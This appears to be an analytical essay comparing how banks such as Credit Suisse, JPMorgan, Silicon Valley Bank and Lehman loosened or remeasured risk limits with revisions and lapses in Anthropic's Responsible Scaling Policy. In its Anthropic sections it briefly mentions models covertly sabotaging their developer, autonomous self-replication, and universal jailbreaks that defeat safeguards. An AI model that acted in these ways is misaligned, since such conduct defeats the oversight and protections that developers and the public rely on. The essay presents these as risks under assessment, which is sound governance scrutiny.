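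The margin was also a fixed sum of money. If Archegos put down $7.5 million on shares worth $100 million and they rose to $150 million, the margin would cover only 5% of the position, down from 7.5%. A rising market therefore increased the bank's exposure while the margin covered a smaller share of it. The PRA, a British bank regulator, made the same point in its own notice on the case.

The excess began in spring 2020 and grew quickly.

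| Date | Measure | Exposure | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Potential exposure | More than $200 million | $20 million |
| 16 July 2020 | Loss in a severe crash | More than $600 million | $250 million |
| 22 July 2020 | Loss in a severe crash | $828 million | $250 million |
| August 2020 | Potential exposure | Just under $530 million | $20 million |
| 1 September 2020 | Loss in a "bad week" | Nearly $500 million | $250 million |

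The bank had an excuse for ignoring the potential exposure figures. It had changed how it calculated them in January 2020, and staff on both the trading and the control side distrusted the results for every client. But Archegos also exceeded its limit on a separate measure, the crash scenario, virtually every week from late July 2020 until it defaulted the following March.

At the end of August the credit risk department insisted that Archegos stop adding to its positions on the existing terms. The business instead proposed measuring the positions against a milder scenario, "Bad Week", rather than "Severe Equity Crash". It argued that Archegos held shares in large companies that were easy to sell, and that the bank could end the swaps at any time. The risk department agreed. Within days the reported exposure fell from almost three and a half times the limit to less than twice, mostly because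 the new scenario assumed a smaller crash. The bank kept the milder scenario until February 2021.

In March 2020 another hedge fund, Malachite, defaulted and cost Credit Suisse $214 million, after bringing in $6.9 million of revenue over the whole relationship. The bank responded by creating a committee to review clients whose risk was large compared with the income they produced. Archegos was on the agenda at its first meeting, in late September 2020. The head of the risk team inside the business, who had previously covered Archegos as a salesperson, pointed out that the client had never missed a margin call. The committee asked the credit staff to report any changes and return to the subject at "a future meeting", but set no deadline for ending the breaches. It did not discuss Archegos again for more than five months.

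Meanwhile, the business and the credit risk department twice asked to raise the scenario appetite of the British subsidiary that held the swaps temporarily to cover the excess, which amounted to a waiver. The credit staff warned that a sudden margin increase could do "irreversible damage to the client relationship", and a senior risk officer approved the higher appetite without comment. Early in 2021 the credit staff lowered Archegos's credit rating. The bank's guidance for the new rating allowed a potential exposure of at most $10 million, but the bank raised Archegos's potential exposure limit from $20 million to $50 million. It also doubled the scenario limit to $500 million, and Archegos remained over both limits.

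In February the credit risk department asked the business to collect another $1 billion of margin from Archegos. The business replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". It asked Archegos for $750 million and got $500 million, largely by reclassifying money that Archegos already held at the bank. Software engineers calculated that Archegos would owe a further $3 billion if the bank applied the rules it already used for the client's ordinary share trading. Paul Weiss found no evidence that the business gave the risk department this figure. The bank instead used more lenient rules to demand about $1.3 billion, and Archegos ignored the demand.

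The committee met again on 8 March 2021. It decided to move Archegos to the new rules within a couple of weeks, and to ask for $250 million if there was no progress by the middle of the following week. Between 11 and 19 March, the bank instead paid $2.4 billion back to Archegos at the client's request, with the approval of the business's own risk team and the credit risk department. Archegos's largest holdings then fell sharply, and it defaulted on 26 March. The head of the investment bank and the group's chief risk officer recalled first hearing of Archegos two days before the default.

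Paul Weiss found no fraud or ill intent, and concluded that the bank's risk systems had worked but people ignored the danger they identified. The commercial motive is unusually well documented because staff wrote down their fear of losing the client. However, the board commissioned the review, which gave Paul Weiss some reason to place the failure below the board. The trading staff's arguments also sounded better in 2020 than they do now, and it is uncertain how much the bank would have saved by being firm with Archegos. An extra $3 billion of margin would have absorbed more than half of the eventual loss, but Archegos might have refused to pay and taken its swaps to a competitor, which would have been a good result for Credit Suisse.

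Credit Suisse imposed serious penalties over Archegos only after it had lost the money. It punished 23 people, including nine executives it dismissed, and recovered about $70 million in pay, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse claws back pay as it faults staff for Archegos*. The limits had not forced anyone to reduce the position, and staff who wanted to reduce it had to persuade the business each time. Credit Suisse was not the only bank to treat limits as negotiable. JPMorgan Chase also traded through repeated limit breaches in 2012.

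### Anthropic's missed requirements

AI companies have disclosed fewer and much smaller breaches. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and reported four ways it had fallen short of the letter of the policy's requirements. It judged the risk minimal in every case.

In the clearest case, Anthropic's policy required tests for dangerous abilities every three months, and the company completed its latest round three days late. It said the extra days had let its teams improve the tests. In its new policy, Anthropic clarified how to measure the interval and extended it to six months, arguing that a short deadline led to rushed, poorer tests.

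In another case, Anthropic had replaced the placeholder tasks for testing a model's autonomy, although the old policy could be read as requiring a formal amendment first. It then removed the ambiguity. Some tests had also omitted basic methods of drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, and Anthropic began tracking such gaps. Anthropic had not designed its tests in one area to establish the safety margin that the old policy mentioned for a sixfold increase in scale. It said its methods could not yet predict such a margin with confidence, and changed the policy to acknowledge this.

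Outsiders would probably never have learned of the three-day overrun if Anthropic had not disclosed it. They could recognise it as a breach only because the original rule contained a number, and a rule that required only "regular testing" would have spared the company the embarrassment.

Anthropic's remedy for the late tests is less reassuring. Missing a three-month deadline by three days could justify a short waiver or an interval of 100 days, but Anthropic doubled the interval to six months. Its reason concerned the quality of the tests and may well be right, and there is no evidence that a product launch influenced the decision. Still, Anthropic responded to a missed requirement by making it easier to meet, and the lesson it stated was that its policies needed more flexibility as well as better tracking of compliance.

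The blogger thezvi (2026) offers a reasonable standard for such cases in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Companies must be able to relax a rule on good evidence, since otherwise they would never dare to write a strict one. But they should need much stronger grounds when an event is already pressing them to relax it, and should sometimes accept the consequences of following a rule they have come to think is silly. By that standard, Anthropic could have kept the three-month interval for another round or two and published what the rushed tests had missed.

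### Eleven months without a filter

Anthropic disclosed a much larger failure in its Risk Report of August 2026. The company uses classifiers, programs that check conversations and block help with biological weapons, and first released models with these safeguards in May 2025. From then until April 2026, the blocking classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that this involved roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges, or about 400,000 a day. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

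The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It turned off the blocking and, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) emphasises, the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. In plans published in October 2024, Anthropic had described several layers of protection, each meant to catch what the previous one missed, but this setting disabled two of them. The non-binding plans also allowed looser safeguards for trusted partners after Anthropic had vetted them, but outside vendors did the vetting, and Anthropic now considers many of their checks inadequate.

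Anthropic later had one of its models search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, 378 were deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the danger to the public, partly because most of the conversations were short. The review is fairly good evidence about harm, although it depends on the model's ability to recognise dangerous conversations.

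Unlike Credit Suisse's managers, who saw their breaches in weekly reports and tolerated them, Anthropic did not know about this breach, and no commercial motive is apparent. The case still shows that a safeguard a policy depends on can stop working for most of a year while the company reports no problem. In February 2026, with the filters still off, Anthropic published its first Risk Report, which assessed how far its models posed catastrophic risks but did not consider the contractor platforms. Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low", and accepts that the discovery makes other unknown gaps more likely.

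Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, since companies do not automatically correct their own favourable safety reports. The Next Web noted that no competitor had released anything comparable about its own safeguards. thezvi, who is often critical of the company, came away slightly more positive about it, assuming Anthropic had not left out the worst.

In response, Anthropic closed the gap, searched the old conversations and changed a rating from "very low" to "low". The new rating has no evident effect on what the company may do, and thezvi doubts that the labels have a strict definition. The three accounts contain no mention of a delayed release or a penalty for anyone responsible. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to request an external review of a Risk Report since April 2026, but the trustees had not requested one when the August report came out.

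## Changing how the risk is measured

When Credit Suisse switched to a milder crash scenario, its reported exposure to Archegos fell, although it still held the same swaps. Changing the measure can give a trading desk as much room to take risk as raising the limit. If the new figure is below the limit, the board sees an unchanged limit and no breach.

### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. The office's London traders also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. One trader's positions grew so large that rivals called him the London Whale. In 2013 a task force set up by the bank and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations each published a report on the portfolio's losses. The Senate report was titled *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*.

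Late in 2011 senior managers wanted the portfolio to use less of the bank's capital. According to the task force, a trader estimated that selling about a third of the portfolio would cost slightly more than $500 million. To avoid that loss, which was smaller than the eventual one, the traders added positions meant to offset the old ones, so the portfolio grew.

In mid-January 2012 the office's VaR exceeded its limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its own limit of $125 million. Chief executive Jamie Dimon and the chief risk officer approved a bank-wide limit of $140 million until the end of the month, and the office got a temporary limit of $105 million. Staff expected to need the extra room only briefly, because they had developed a new VaR model and calculated that it would cut the office's figure by 44%. The bank's model reviewers approved the model on 30 January, and the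 bank applied it from 27 January.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Office's VaR, 27 January | $132 million | $66 million |
| Against the usual $95 million limit | $37 million over | $29 million under |
| Average VaR, January to March | $129 million | $67 million |

The office was over even its temporary limit under the old model but well below it under the new one, although the traders had not reduced the risk. If VaR rises in proportion to the positions, the office could now increase its positions by more than two-fifths before VaR reached $95 million again. The old model would then have given a VaR of $190 million.

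The new model also contained an arithmetic error. Staff ran it on spreadsheets and copied data between them by hand. The spreadsheet should have measured each rate's movement by dividing the change by the average of the old and new rates. It divided by their sum instead, which halved every result. A rise from 100 to 110 should count as 9.5% (10 ÷ 105), but the spreadsheet gave 4.8% (10 ÷ 210). VaR depends on how much rates move, and the task force thought the error had probably lowered it. The error may not account for the whole fall, because the new model also differed from the old one by design.

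The staff had started work on the model in 2011, before January's breach, and may well have done so because they believed the old model overstated the risk. But the task force found some evidence that the pressure to end the breach hurried the reviewers and made them more willing to overlook flaws. The reviewers approved the model after only limited testing against past results.

Other measures still showed the danger. One limit restricted how much the office's positions could gain or lose from a tiny change in credit spreads, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay. The office exceeded it by 100% in January, by 270% in early February and by more than 1,000% in mid-April. The Senate subcommittee counted over 330 breaches across five kinds of measure in the first four months of the year. In February another of the bank's models estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in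 a year, and a risk manager in the office dismissed the estimate as "garbage". By the end of March the traders had tripled the portfolio's net face value, from $51 billion to $157 billion, and it went on to lose at least $6.2 billion.

Investors learned of the new model late. In April JPMorgan reported an average VaR of $67 million for the quarter, and in May it revised the figure to $129 million, according to InvestmentNews' *Hardy har VAR*. By then the bank had gone back to its old model and was warning of a $2 billion loss.

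VaR describes an ordinary bad day, so no VaR figure would have predicted a loss of $6.2 billion. But if the bank had kept the old model and enforced the $95 million limit, the office would have had to shrink the portfolio in January, before most of the growth. Selling would have been expensive, as the traders had said, but it would probably have cost far less than $6.2 billion.

### Silicon Valley Bank's deposits

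Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as its customers deposited money they had raised. It put most of these deposits into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose sharply in 2022. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion in a day, and regulators closed the bank the next morning.

The bank measured this danger in two ways. It estimated how a change in rates would affect its net interest income over the following year, which is what it earns on its assets minus what it pays for its funding. For a longer-term measure, it recalculated its economic value of equity (EVE) for a hypothetical jump in rates. EVE is the present value of everything the bank owns minus the present value of everything it owes, and the bank limited how far EVE could fall in such a test.

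The result depends heavily on how long depositors will stay, which the bank has to guess because most of them can leave whenever they like. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of securities, $90 billion of deposits and $10 billion of equity. Its securities have a duration of five years, so they lose about 5% of their value when rates rise by one percentage point. The bank also gains something on its deposits when rates rise, because cheap funding is then worth more. The longer it expects to keep the deposits, the larger that gain. Its limit allows EVE to fall by 20%.

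| Assumed duration of deposits | Loss on securities | Gain on deposits | Fall in EVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $5 billion | $2.7 billion | $2.3 billion (23%) |
| 4 years | $5 billion | $3.6 billion | $1.4 billion (14%) |
| None: depositors leave at once | $5 billion | Nothing | $5 billion (50%) |

Adding a year to the assumption ends the breach, and the bank still owns the same securities.

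Silicon Valley Bank made this kind of change in April 2022. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, part of its April 2023 review of the failure, the bank lengthened the assumed duration of its deposits based on a study by a consultant and its own analysts. The change made the bank's risk appear lower without removing any from its balance sheet. The Federal Reserve called the assumption poorly supported. Many of the deposits were new, so the bank had little history for them, and customers tend to move their money sooner when rates are rising. The bank also did no back-testing, which compares a model's past predictions with actual outcomes.

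The new assumption helped only for a while before economic value of equity (EVE) went back over its limits. Rates kept rising and customers moved money out of accounts that paid no interest, so deposits became shorter-lived while the bank was assuming they would last longer. In the bank's own chart, EVE under a one-percentage-point rise in rates was over its limits for most of the time between September 2020 and October 2022. The Federal Reserve found that the bank had been breaching its long-term interest-rate limits on and off since 2017.

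Reducing the risk would have meant giving up income. Instead, the bank increased the risk by starting to remove its hedges against rising rates in March 2022, partly to take the profit on them and partly because it now worried more about falling rates. It removed the rest in July. Senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and shareholder returns, and took no measure of risk into account.

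None of this breached the bank's risk appetite statement, because EVE wasn't in it. The only interest-rate measure the board had included was net interest income, tested against a gradual fall in rates of one percentage point, but the bank failed after rates rose. The board's risk committee did receive reports of the EVE breaches, but the Federal Reserve found no evidence that the full board knew of them. It also found no explanation of how the bank had set its limits and no sign that anyone had reviewed their level since at least 2018. The EVE limit may have been too tight, but if the managers thought so, they could have asked for a higher one and explained why.

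The bank did something similar with its liquidity stress test, which estimates whether a bank could meet demands for cash in a crisis. At the end of August 2022, the test showed a shortfall of roughly $18 billion over 30 days. In October, the managers changed how they treated undrawn loans and payments within the day, which lowered the requirement by about $8 billion and $5 billion, together more than two-thirds of August's shortfall. The managers also started to arrange more borrowing but had not finished when the bank failed.

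The managers' motive is less certain here than at JPMorgan. The Federal Reserve could not establish the purpose of the October changes from the bank's records or its own examiners. It objected to them anyway, saying that a bank should restore compliance by improving its actual position. The examiners had known about the changes and planned to assess them in 2023. They had also accepted the bank's description of the 30-day shortfall as merely "operational", when the bank was apparently breaking a regulation. The Federal Reserve had a reason to blame the bank for a failure that happened under its supervision, and the bank had no working chief risk officer for much of 2022. But the Federal Reserve also blamed its own staff at length.

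More honest assumptions might not have saved the bank from the run, which was faster than any before it. But managers would have kept seeing both breaches for most of a year, while the bank still had time to raise money or sell securities in an orderly way.

### How common under-reporting is

Failed risk models at two notorious banks could be a coincidence. In *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) looked for a pattern among large banks in the United States, Europe and Canada. They used the fact that regulators base capital requirements on VaR figures that banks calculate themselves, so a bank that reports a lower VaR needs less capital.

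Regulators check for this by counting exceptions, the days on which a bank's trading loss exceeds its VaR. The bank's required capital is its VaR times a multiplier, which is 3 for up to four exceptions in a year and rises to 4 for ten or more. The multiplier alone is a weak deterrent. Suppose a bank's true VaR is $100 million, so that it needs $300 million of capital. If it reports $50 million, it needs only $150 million, and even if regulators later apply the highest multiplier, it needs only $200 million. Regulators can also make the bank correct its model, and they scrutinise banks with too many exceptions more closely.

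A bank's daily loss should exceed its 99% VaR estimate, which counts as an exception, on one day in 100, or 0.63 times in a quarter with 63 trading days. This should hold for both cautious and reckless banks, since each is measured against its own estimate. Begley and colleagues studied 497 quarterly observations of individual banks between 2002 and 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions a quarter, close to the expected 0.63, but the rate varied widely over the period. It was 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 during the crisis years of 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 afterwards.

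When a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, more than twice the average, after allowing for lasting differences between banks and for events that hit all of them in the same quarter. The effect was larger at banks with big trading businesses and at banks whose shares had just done badly, which would have found it hardest to raise new capital. This pattern is stronger evidence that banks understated their risk than the rise in exceptions after 2006, because a crisis surprises everyone.

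Another possible explanation is that weak banks have weak models, and both weaknesses show up in a crisis. To test this, the three economists compared banks just on either side of the line between four exceptions and five. A bank that has crossed the line already faces much of the extra scrutiny, so it has less to lose from further exceptions. Banks just above the line had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter as banks just below it. This isn't decisive, because a bank with five recent exceptions may just have a worse model than a bank with four. But a small difference in model quality is unlikely to produce so large a gap, and the main result held when the economists controlled for each bank's earlier exceptions.

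They also found a likely method, since VaR should rise after volatile markets but rose less at banks with little capital. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova used hand-collected data to examine the choices behind VaR models directly. Reported risk varied with the simulation method, the holding period and the length of price history a bank used, and banks with low equity chose less conservative methods.

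Banks' estimates of loan risk show the same tendency. In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2014), João Santos and Matthew Plosser studied loans that several American banks had made jointly. Banks with less capital gave lower estimates of the chance that the borrower would default. Because the banks were assessing the same borrower, the difference can't be explained by weaker banks lending to different people. Across a portfolio it could reach one percentage point, enough to raise the capital ratio of a typical loan portfolio by as much as a third.

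In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied loan records from Germany, where banks began to use their own models for capital requirements in 2007. They found that the models understated actual default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the new system defaulted more often than loans made under the old standard rules, but banks had to hold less capital against them. The banks also charged higher interest on those loans, which suggests they knew the loans were riskier than their models estimated.

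A bank can also adjust the other side of the ratio, its reported capital. Mosk, Ongena and colleagues report in *Supranational Rules, National Discretion* that after European regulators required higher capital in 2011, banks raised their reported capital largely by changing the deductions the rules require. The banks did not increase their book equity to match or reduce their risk. The extent of these changes varied by country, which suggests that some national authorities were allowing them.

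These studies concern capital requirements, and the temptation to understate risk may be weaker or stronger for a trading desk's internal limit. Statistics also can't identify the manager who picked a convenient assumption. But the studies make it hard to dismiss JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank as isolated cases, because when banks choose their own measure and a low reading saves them money, the readings tend to be too low when the saving matters most.

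### Tests that a model outgrows

AI companies' tests also become less informative as models improve. If a model cannot finish a set of research tasks, that is good evidence that it is below a threshold. Once it finishes nearly all of them, the company learns little from the score, because the model's ability may be slightly or far beyond what the tests can measure. Someone then has to write harder tests or rely on judgement.

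Anthropic reached this stage with Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6, released the following February. The threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic's policy at the time required the company to set out the most immediate risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had mitigated them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

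The main such assessment was a staff survey. According to Anthropic's safety report for Opus 4.6, most of the automated tests had become too easy for the model. The company asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months if it had better tools, and none thought so. But they estimated that it made them 30% to 700% more productive, with a median of 100%, a doubling. Anthropic had relied on a similar survey for Opus 4.5 of 18 heavy users, none of whom believed that model could fully replace a junior researcher either.

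This differs from what JPMorgan did, because a high score on the old tests had never counted as crossing the threshold. The tests could only show that a model was below it. Still, when they could no longer show that, Anthropic turned to softer evidence from its own employees, and this evidence supported the answer that was easier for the company.

Anthropic did make less depend on whether a model crossed the threshold. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than that one. These reports assess the danger that a model might covertly work against its developer or users. Anthropic published one for Opus 4.6, so it did much of the work that crossing the threshold would have required, although it had concluded that the model was below it. Silicon Valley Bank's managers, by contrast, used a favourable assumption to avoid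 acting on the risk.

The Risk Report that Anthropic published later in February also concluded that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, reviewed that part of the report in May with access to some non-public material, and found that the report did not adequately support the conclusion.

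METR thought the survey of 16 employees provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the possible answers were too coarse, and the framing of the questions was flawed. Even if the sample had been random, a unanimous "no" would be compatible with about one in six of their colleagues saying "yes". Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected to the argument itself, which neglected the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research well before automating it completely.

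People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In an earlier METR trial, published in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had slowed them down by 19%. That mistake would tend to make employees overrate a model, so there is some reason to trust them when they say it can't replace a researcher, but not when they estimate how much it speeds them up. Those estimates matter because METR considered acceleration part of the danger.

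METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone, but it had seen other evidence since the release of Opus 4.6, including results from its own tests. It also noted that nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in an important field. This is weaker evidence, since a company that had managed it might keep quiet. Customers had been using the model for about three months by then, so some of the evidence that reassured METR could not have informed the decision to release it.

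METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response, so it published two reviews. The first assessed the report as METR originally received it, and the second allowed for the expected changes. An appendix covered the differences, and METR advised readers to use the first review. Readers can therefore see how strong the original evidence was before outside criticism improved it.

### A better measure or a convenient one

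A new measure may produce a lower figure because it is more accurate. The banks that Begley and colleagues studied had only a seventh of the expected exceptions between 2002 and 2006, so their VaR was too high for those calm years, and a more accurate model would have lowered it. Credit Suisse also had reason to distrust its potential exposure figures. A rule against changing measures would have left Credit Suisse and the other banks with bad ones.

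The timing of the validation helps distinguish the two. The people testing a new model don't know which result will save the business money next week until a breach has happened. JPMorgan's staff began work on its new model before a breach, but its reviewers approved it during one, and Silicon Valley Bank lengthened its deposit assumption after years of breaches. Timing can mislead, though, because managers who see a breach coming may commission a model that gives lower risk estimates well in advance. The validation also has to include a test the new model could fail, such as counting how often past losses would have exceeded its estimates.

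Reporting the old and new figures together for some months also helps. A board that saw $132 million beside $66 million would know that the breach had ended because the model changed. Some people inside JPMorgan did know this, but the portfolio kept growing, so the comparison has to reach someone with the authority and willingness to object.

A bank could go further and rescale the limit whenever it changes the model:

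new limit = old limit × (new figure ÷ old figure), both for the same positions

For JPMorgan's office, the rescaled limit would be $95 million × (66 ÷ 132), or $47.5 million. Its new VaR of $66 million would still have exceeded the limit by the same proportion as before. Under this rule, a new model can never end a breach on the day the bank adopts it. If the managers believe the better model justifies more risk, they have to ask for a higher limit and defend the request. The ratio is exact only for the positions held on that day, so the bank would need to review the rescaled limit as the portfolio changed.

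When a test is no longer informative and an AI company replaces it with a survey, the company has no number to rescale, but it can still check the new measure and keep publishing the old one. METR recommended larger samples, different framing and more finely graded answers, along with other evidence that would give earlier warning of progress. Anthropic could also check the survey answers it already has for accuracy. In February, employees predicted that Opus 4.6 would not become a replacement for a junior researcher within three months. By May, the company could have compared that prediction with what the model was doing.

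## Raising the limit before it is reached

The invented bond desk's managers can make room for more trades without a new VaR model by asking the board to raise the £8 million limit to £10 million. If the board agrees while the desk is still at £7 million, nobody has to explain a breach, and the records will show only a planning decision. That decision may be a good one, since a desk with more capital behind it can afford to lose more.

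Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, raised its main limit three times in about a year. It went bankrupt in September 2008, roughly nine months after the last increase.

### Three increases at Lehman Brothers

The bankruptcy court appointed a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to investigate the failure. His team interviewed more than 250 people, reviewed about 35 million pages, and set out its findings in the nine-volume *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010).

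At Lehman, "risk appetite" was a number staff calculated daily. Lehman Brothers' *SEC Risk Appetite, Risk Equity Review for CSE* (2005) defines it as the revenue the firm was "prepared to lose" in a year, at 95% confidence. Managers based the limit on expected revenue, so that the firm could lose the whole amount and still make an acceptable profit. This method lets an optimistic forecast justify more risk. Suppose a firm expects to earn $6 billion before such losses and wants to keep at least $2.5 billion. Its limit is $3.5 billion. If it raises its forecast to $7 billion, the limit rises to $4.5 billion, even though its capital has not changed.

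| When | Firm-wide limit | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2006, for the 2007 financial year | $2.3 billion to $3.3 billion | Lehman planned to invest more of its own money in property, company takeovers and private equity |
| 7 September 2007 | $3.3 billion to $3.5 billion | Lehman had just begun to count its largest property deal and was over the limit |
| End of 2007, for the 2008 financial year | $3.5 billion to $4.0 billion | Lehman had been over the limit persistently since the summer |

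The first increase was the largest, at 43%, and it came before any breach. The chief risk officer had argued for a smaller one. To justify the higher figure, Lehman changed how it calculated the limit; the previous year's method would have given a result several hundred million dollars lower. The firm used all $3.3 billion within the first few months of the financial year. It would have exceeded the old limit by a billion dollars.

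In May 2007 Lehman committed to buying Archstone, a large owner of apartment buildings. Its share included $2.3 billion of bridge equity, an ownership stake that it hoped to resell quickly. Lehman normally counted a deal's risk as soon as it committed to the deal, but it left this stake out for almost three months while its risk managers tried to calculate a figure they found reasonable. With the stake included, the firm would have been over its limit for much of that time. It counted the stake in August and raised the limit in September. Some of the risk staff doubted that the increase was justified, because revenue was slowing, and by Lehman's own method lower revenue meant a lower limit.

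In testimony to Congress, *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner* (2010), Valukas said it was clear before Lehman committed to Archstone that the deal would take the firm over its risk limit. By October, Lehman's calculated risk was more than 20% above even the new limit of $3.5 billion, which put it above $4.2 billion. Valukas said Lehman ended the breaches by raising the limit again, to $4.0 billion, not by reducing risk. But the increase alone would not have been enough, so the calculated risk must also have fallen somewhat, and Valukas acknowledged that Lehman made some efforts to reduce it.

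The clearest evidence of a commercial motive concerns a separate limit on the size of any one deal. Late in 2006 Lehman's managers decided to disregard this limit because, Valukas found, it had made the firm miss significant opportunities for profit. By July 2007 the firm had committed to about 30 deals that exceeded the limit.

Lehman's stress tests might have alerted the board, but they left out commercial property and private equity. When the firm designed the tests, around 2005, it held little of either, and its staff thought that assets which rarely trade didn't suit a test of short-term shocks. It kept the exclusions as those holdings grew. Until late 2007 the tests also omitted loans that Lehman had promised but not yet made, apparently by mistake. In 2008 the risk staff tried putting the property and private equity back in. One test showed a loss of $9.4 billion, including $7.4 billion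 from the previously excluded assets, and another showed a loss of $13.4 billion, including $10.9 billion from those assets. Nobody showed these results to senior management.

Lehman had told its regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), that nobody could exceed the firm-wide limit "under any circumstances". The SEC received monthly figures and knew about the excesses, but it asked only whether Lehman had reported them to the right people internally.

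Valukas still found no grounds for a claim that the directors or senior officers had breached their duties in managing risk. Lehman was a Delaware company, and Delaware courts rarely second-guess business decisions unless the people who made them were reckless or irrational. The officers had exceeded the limits because they expected the deals to make money, and the limits were internal rules with no legal force. The company's charter also shielded the directors from liability for carelessness, so a claimant would have had to prove that they were disloyal or acted in bad faith, such as by an extreme failure to monitor the business. But the directors had received risk reports at every meeting, which the law allowed them to rely on, and managers had told them that taking more risk was a deliberate strategy.

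Valukas did find grounds for claims elsewhere, over accounting that had temporarily hidden about $50 billion of assets. So his finding on risk reflects how little the law demands of directors, who can let a company raise its own limit to fit the deals it wants without being liable for the result.

### Anthropic's revisions

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, used AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 required stronger protection against misuse and theft.

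Under that version, Anthropic chose its tests for dangerous abilities in advance. Version 2.0, from October 2024, instead requires an affirmative case, which is an argument, based on all the evidence, that a model is far enough below a threshold. Anthropic explained that fixed tests may miss new risks or be stricter than the threshold itself, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. In principle an affirmative case is more demanding, because the company has to show that a model is safe rather than just point to a test that found nothing. However, the company assembles the case after seeing the results, and it decides what counts as enough evidence. The survey of 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6 was evidence of this kind.

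Version 2.0 also introduced the longer testing interval that followed Anthropic's three-day overrun. A model that improves past a threshold just after one round of tests may now go unexamined for twice as long. A fourfold increase in effective compute also triggers a new round. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the methods, so doubling both is enough. Anthropic also dropped a rule that it should use 1% of computing power to draw out a model's abilities in tests. It must now match the effort it expects from an attacker, which is a better aim but much harder for an outsider to check.

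The biggest loosening in version 2.0 concerned autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to keep itself running, copy itself and acquire resources without human help. In version 1.0, reaching this threshold triggered stronger safeguards. Anthropic turned it into a "checkpoint", which triggers more testing and faster preparation of safeguards. The company said it had originally wanted "some threshold" in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it now believed this level of ability did not call for ASL-3. The first threshold was a guess, and a company should be able to correct a bad guess. But in the log Anthropic explains only that its belief changed, and doesn't give the experiment or analysis that changed it, so a reader can't tell how good the correction was.

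The same version removed protection against distillation from the ASL-2 security requirements. Distillation means training a copycat model on another model's answers. Anthropic reasoned that models at that level were not yet dangerous enough for distillation to matter. It also tightened the policy by adding a threshold for models that speed up AI research and requirements for internal criticism and outside expert advice.

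Version 2.1, from March 2025, dropped Anthropic's promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. The promise was designed to ensure that the company always had its next limit in place. By the time it had an ASL-3 model, for example, it would have to know how to recognise an ASL-4 one. Anthropic said that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups, so it would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. That reasoning is sensible, but a company can reconsider a list without producing anything, whereas a missing set of tests would have been an obvious breach. Anthropic made the change less than two months before it activated ASL-3. The same revision partly compensated by adding a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state to develop weapons.

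On 14 May 2025, in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic narrowed the range of thieves that ASL-3 must protect a model's weights against. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". A new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. The standard therefore no longer covered a skilled engineer who planned to steal the weights and sell them without any government's involvement. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 for the first time.

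Anthropic called this a minor revision. It argued that the biological danger at this level comes from many people using an unguarded model, and that this is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a trick that defeats the safeguards on almost any question) than through theft of the weights. Few employees could steal them anyway. For models that automate AI research, Anthropic worried about sabotage inside the company, which does not depend on theft.

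The argument about jailbreaks is incomplete, because a thief who publishes the weights also gives many people an unguarded model, and Anthropic can't patch that model the way it can patch a jailbreak. The number of employees who could steal the weights matters less than it seems, since one is enough. Theft by an insider may still be so unlikely that the money is better spent elsewhere, but Anthropic gave no estimate of how likely it is.

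If Anthropic already had defences against such insiders, it gained nothing by narrowing the standard. If it lacked them, the old wording might have forced it to build them before releasing Claude Opus 4. Its stated reasons fit either case. Of all Anthropic's changes up to that point, this one looks most like erosion, because it removed a specific obligation just before it would have taken effect.

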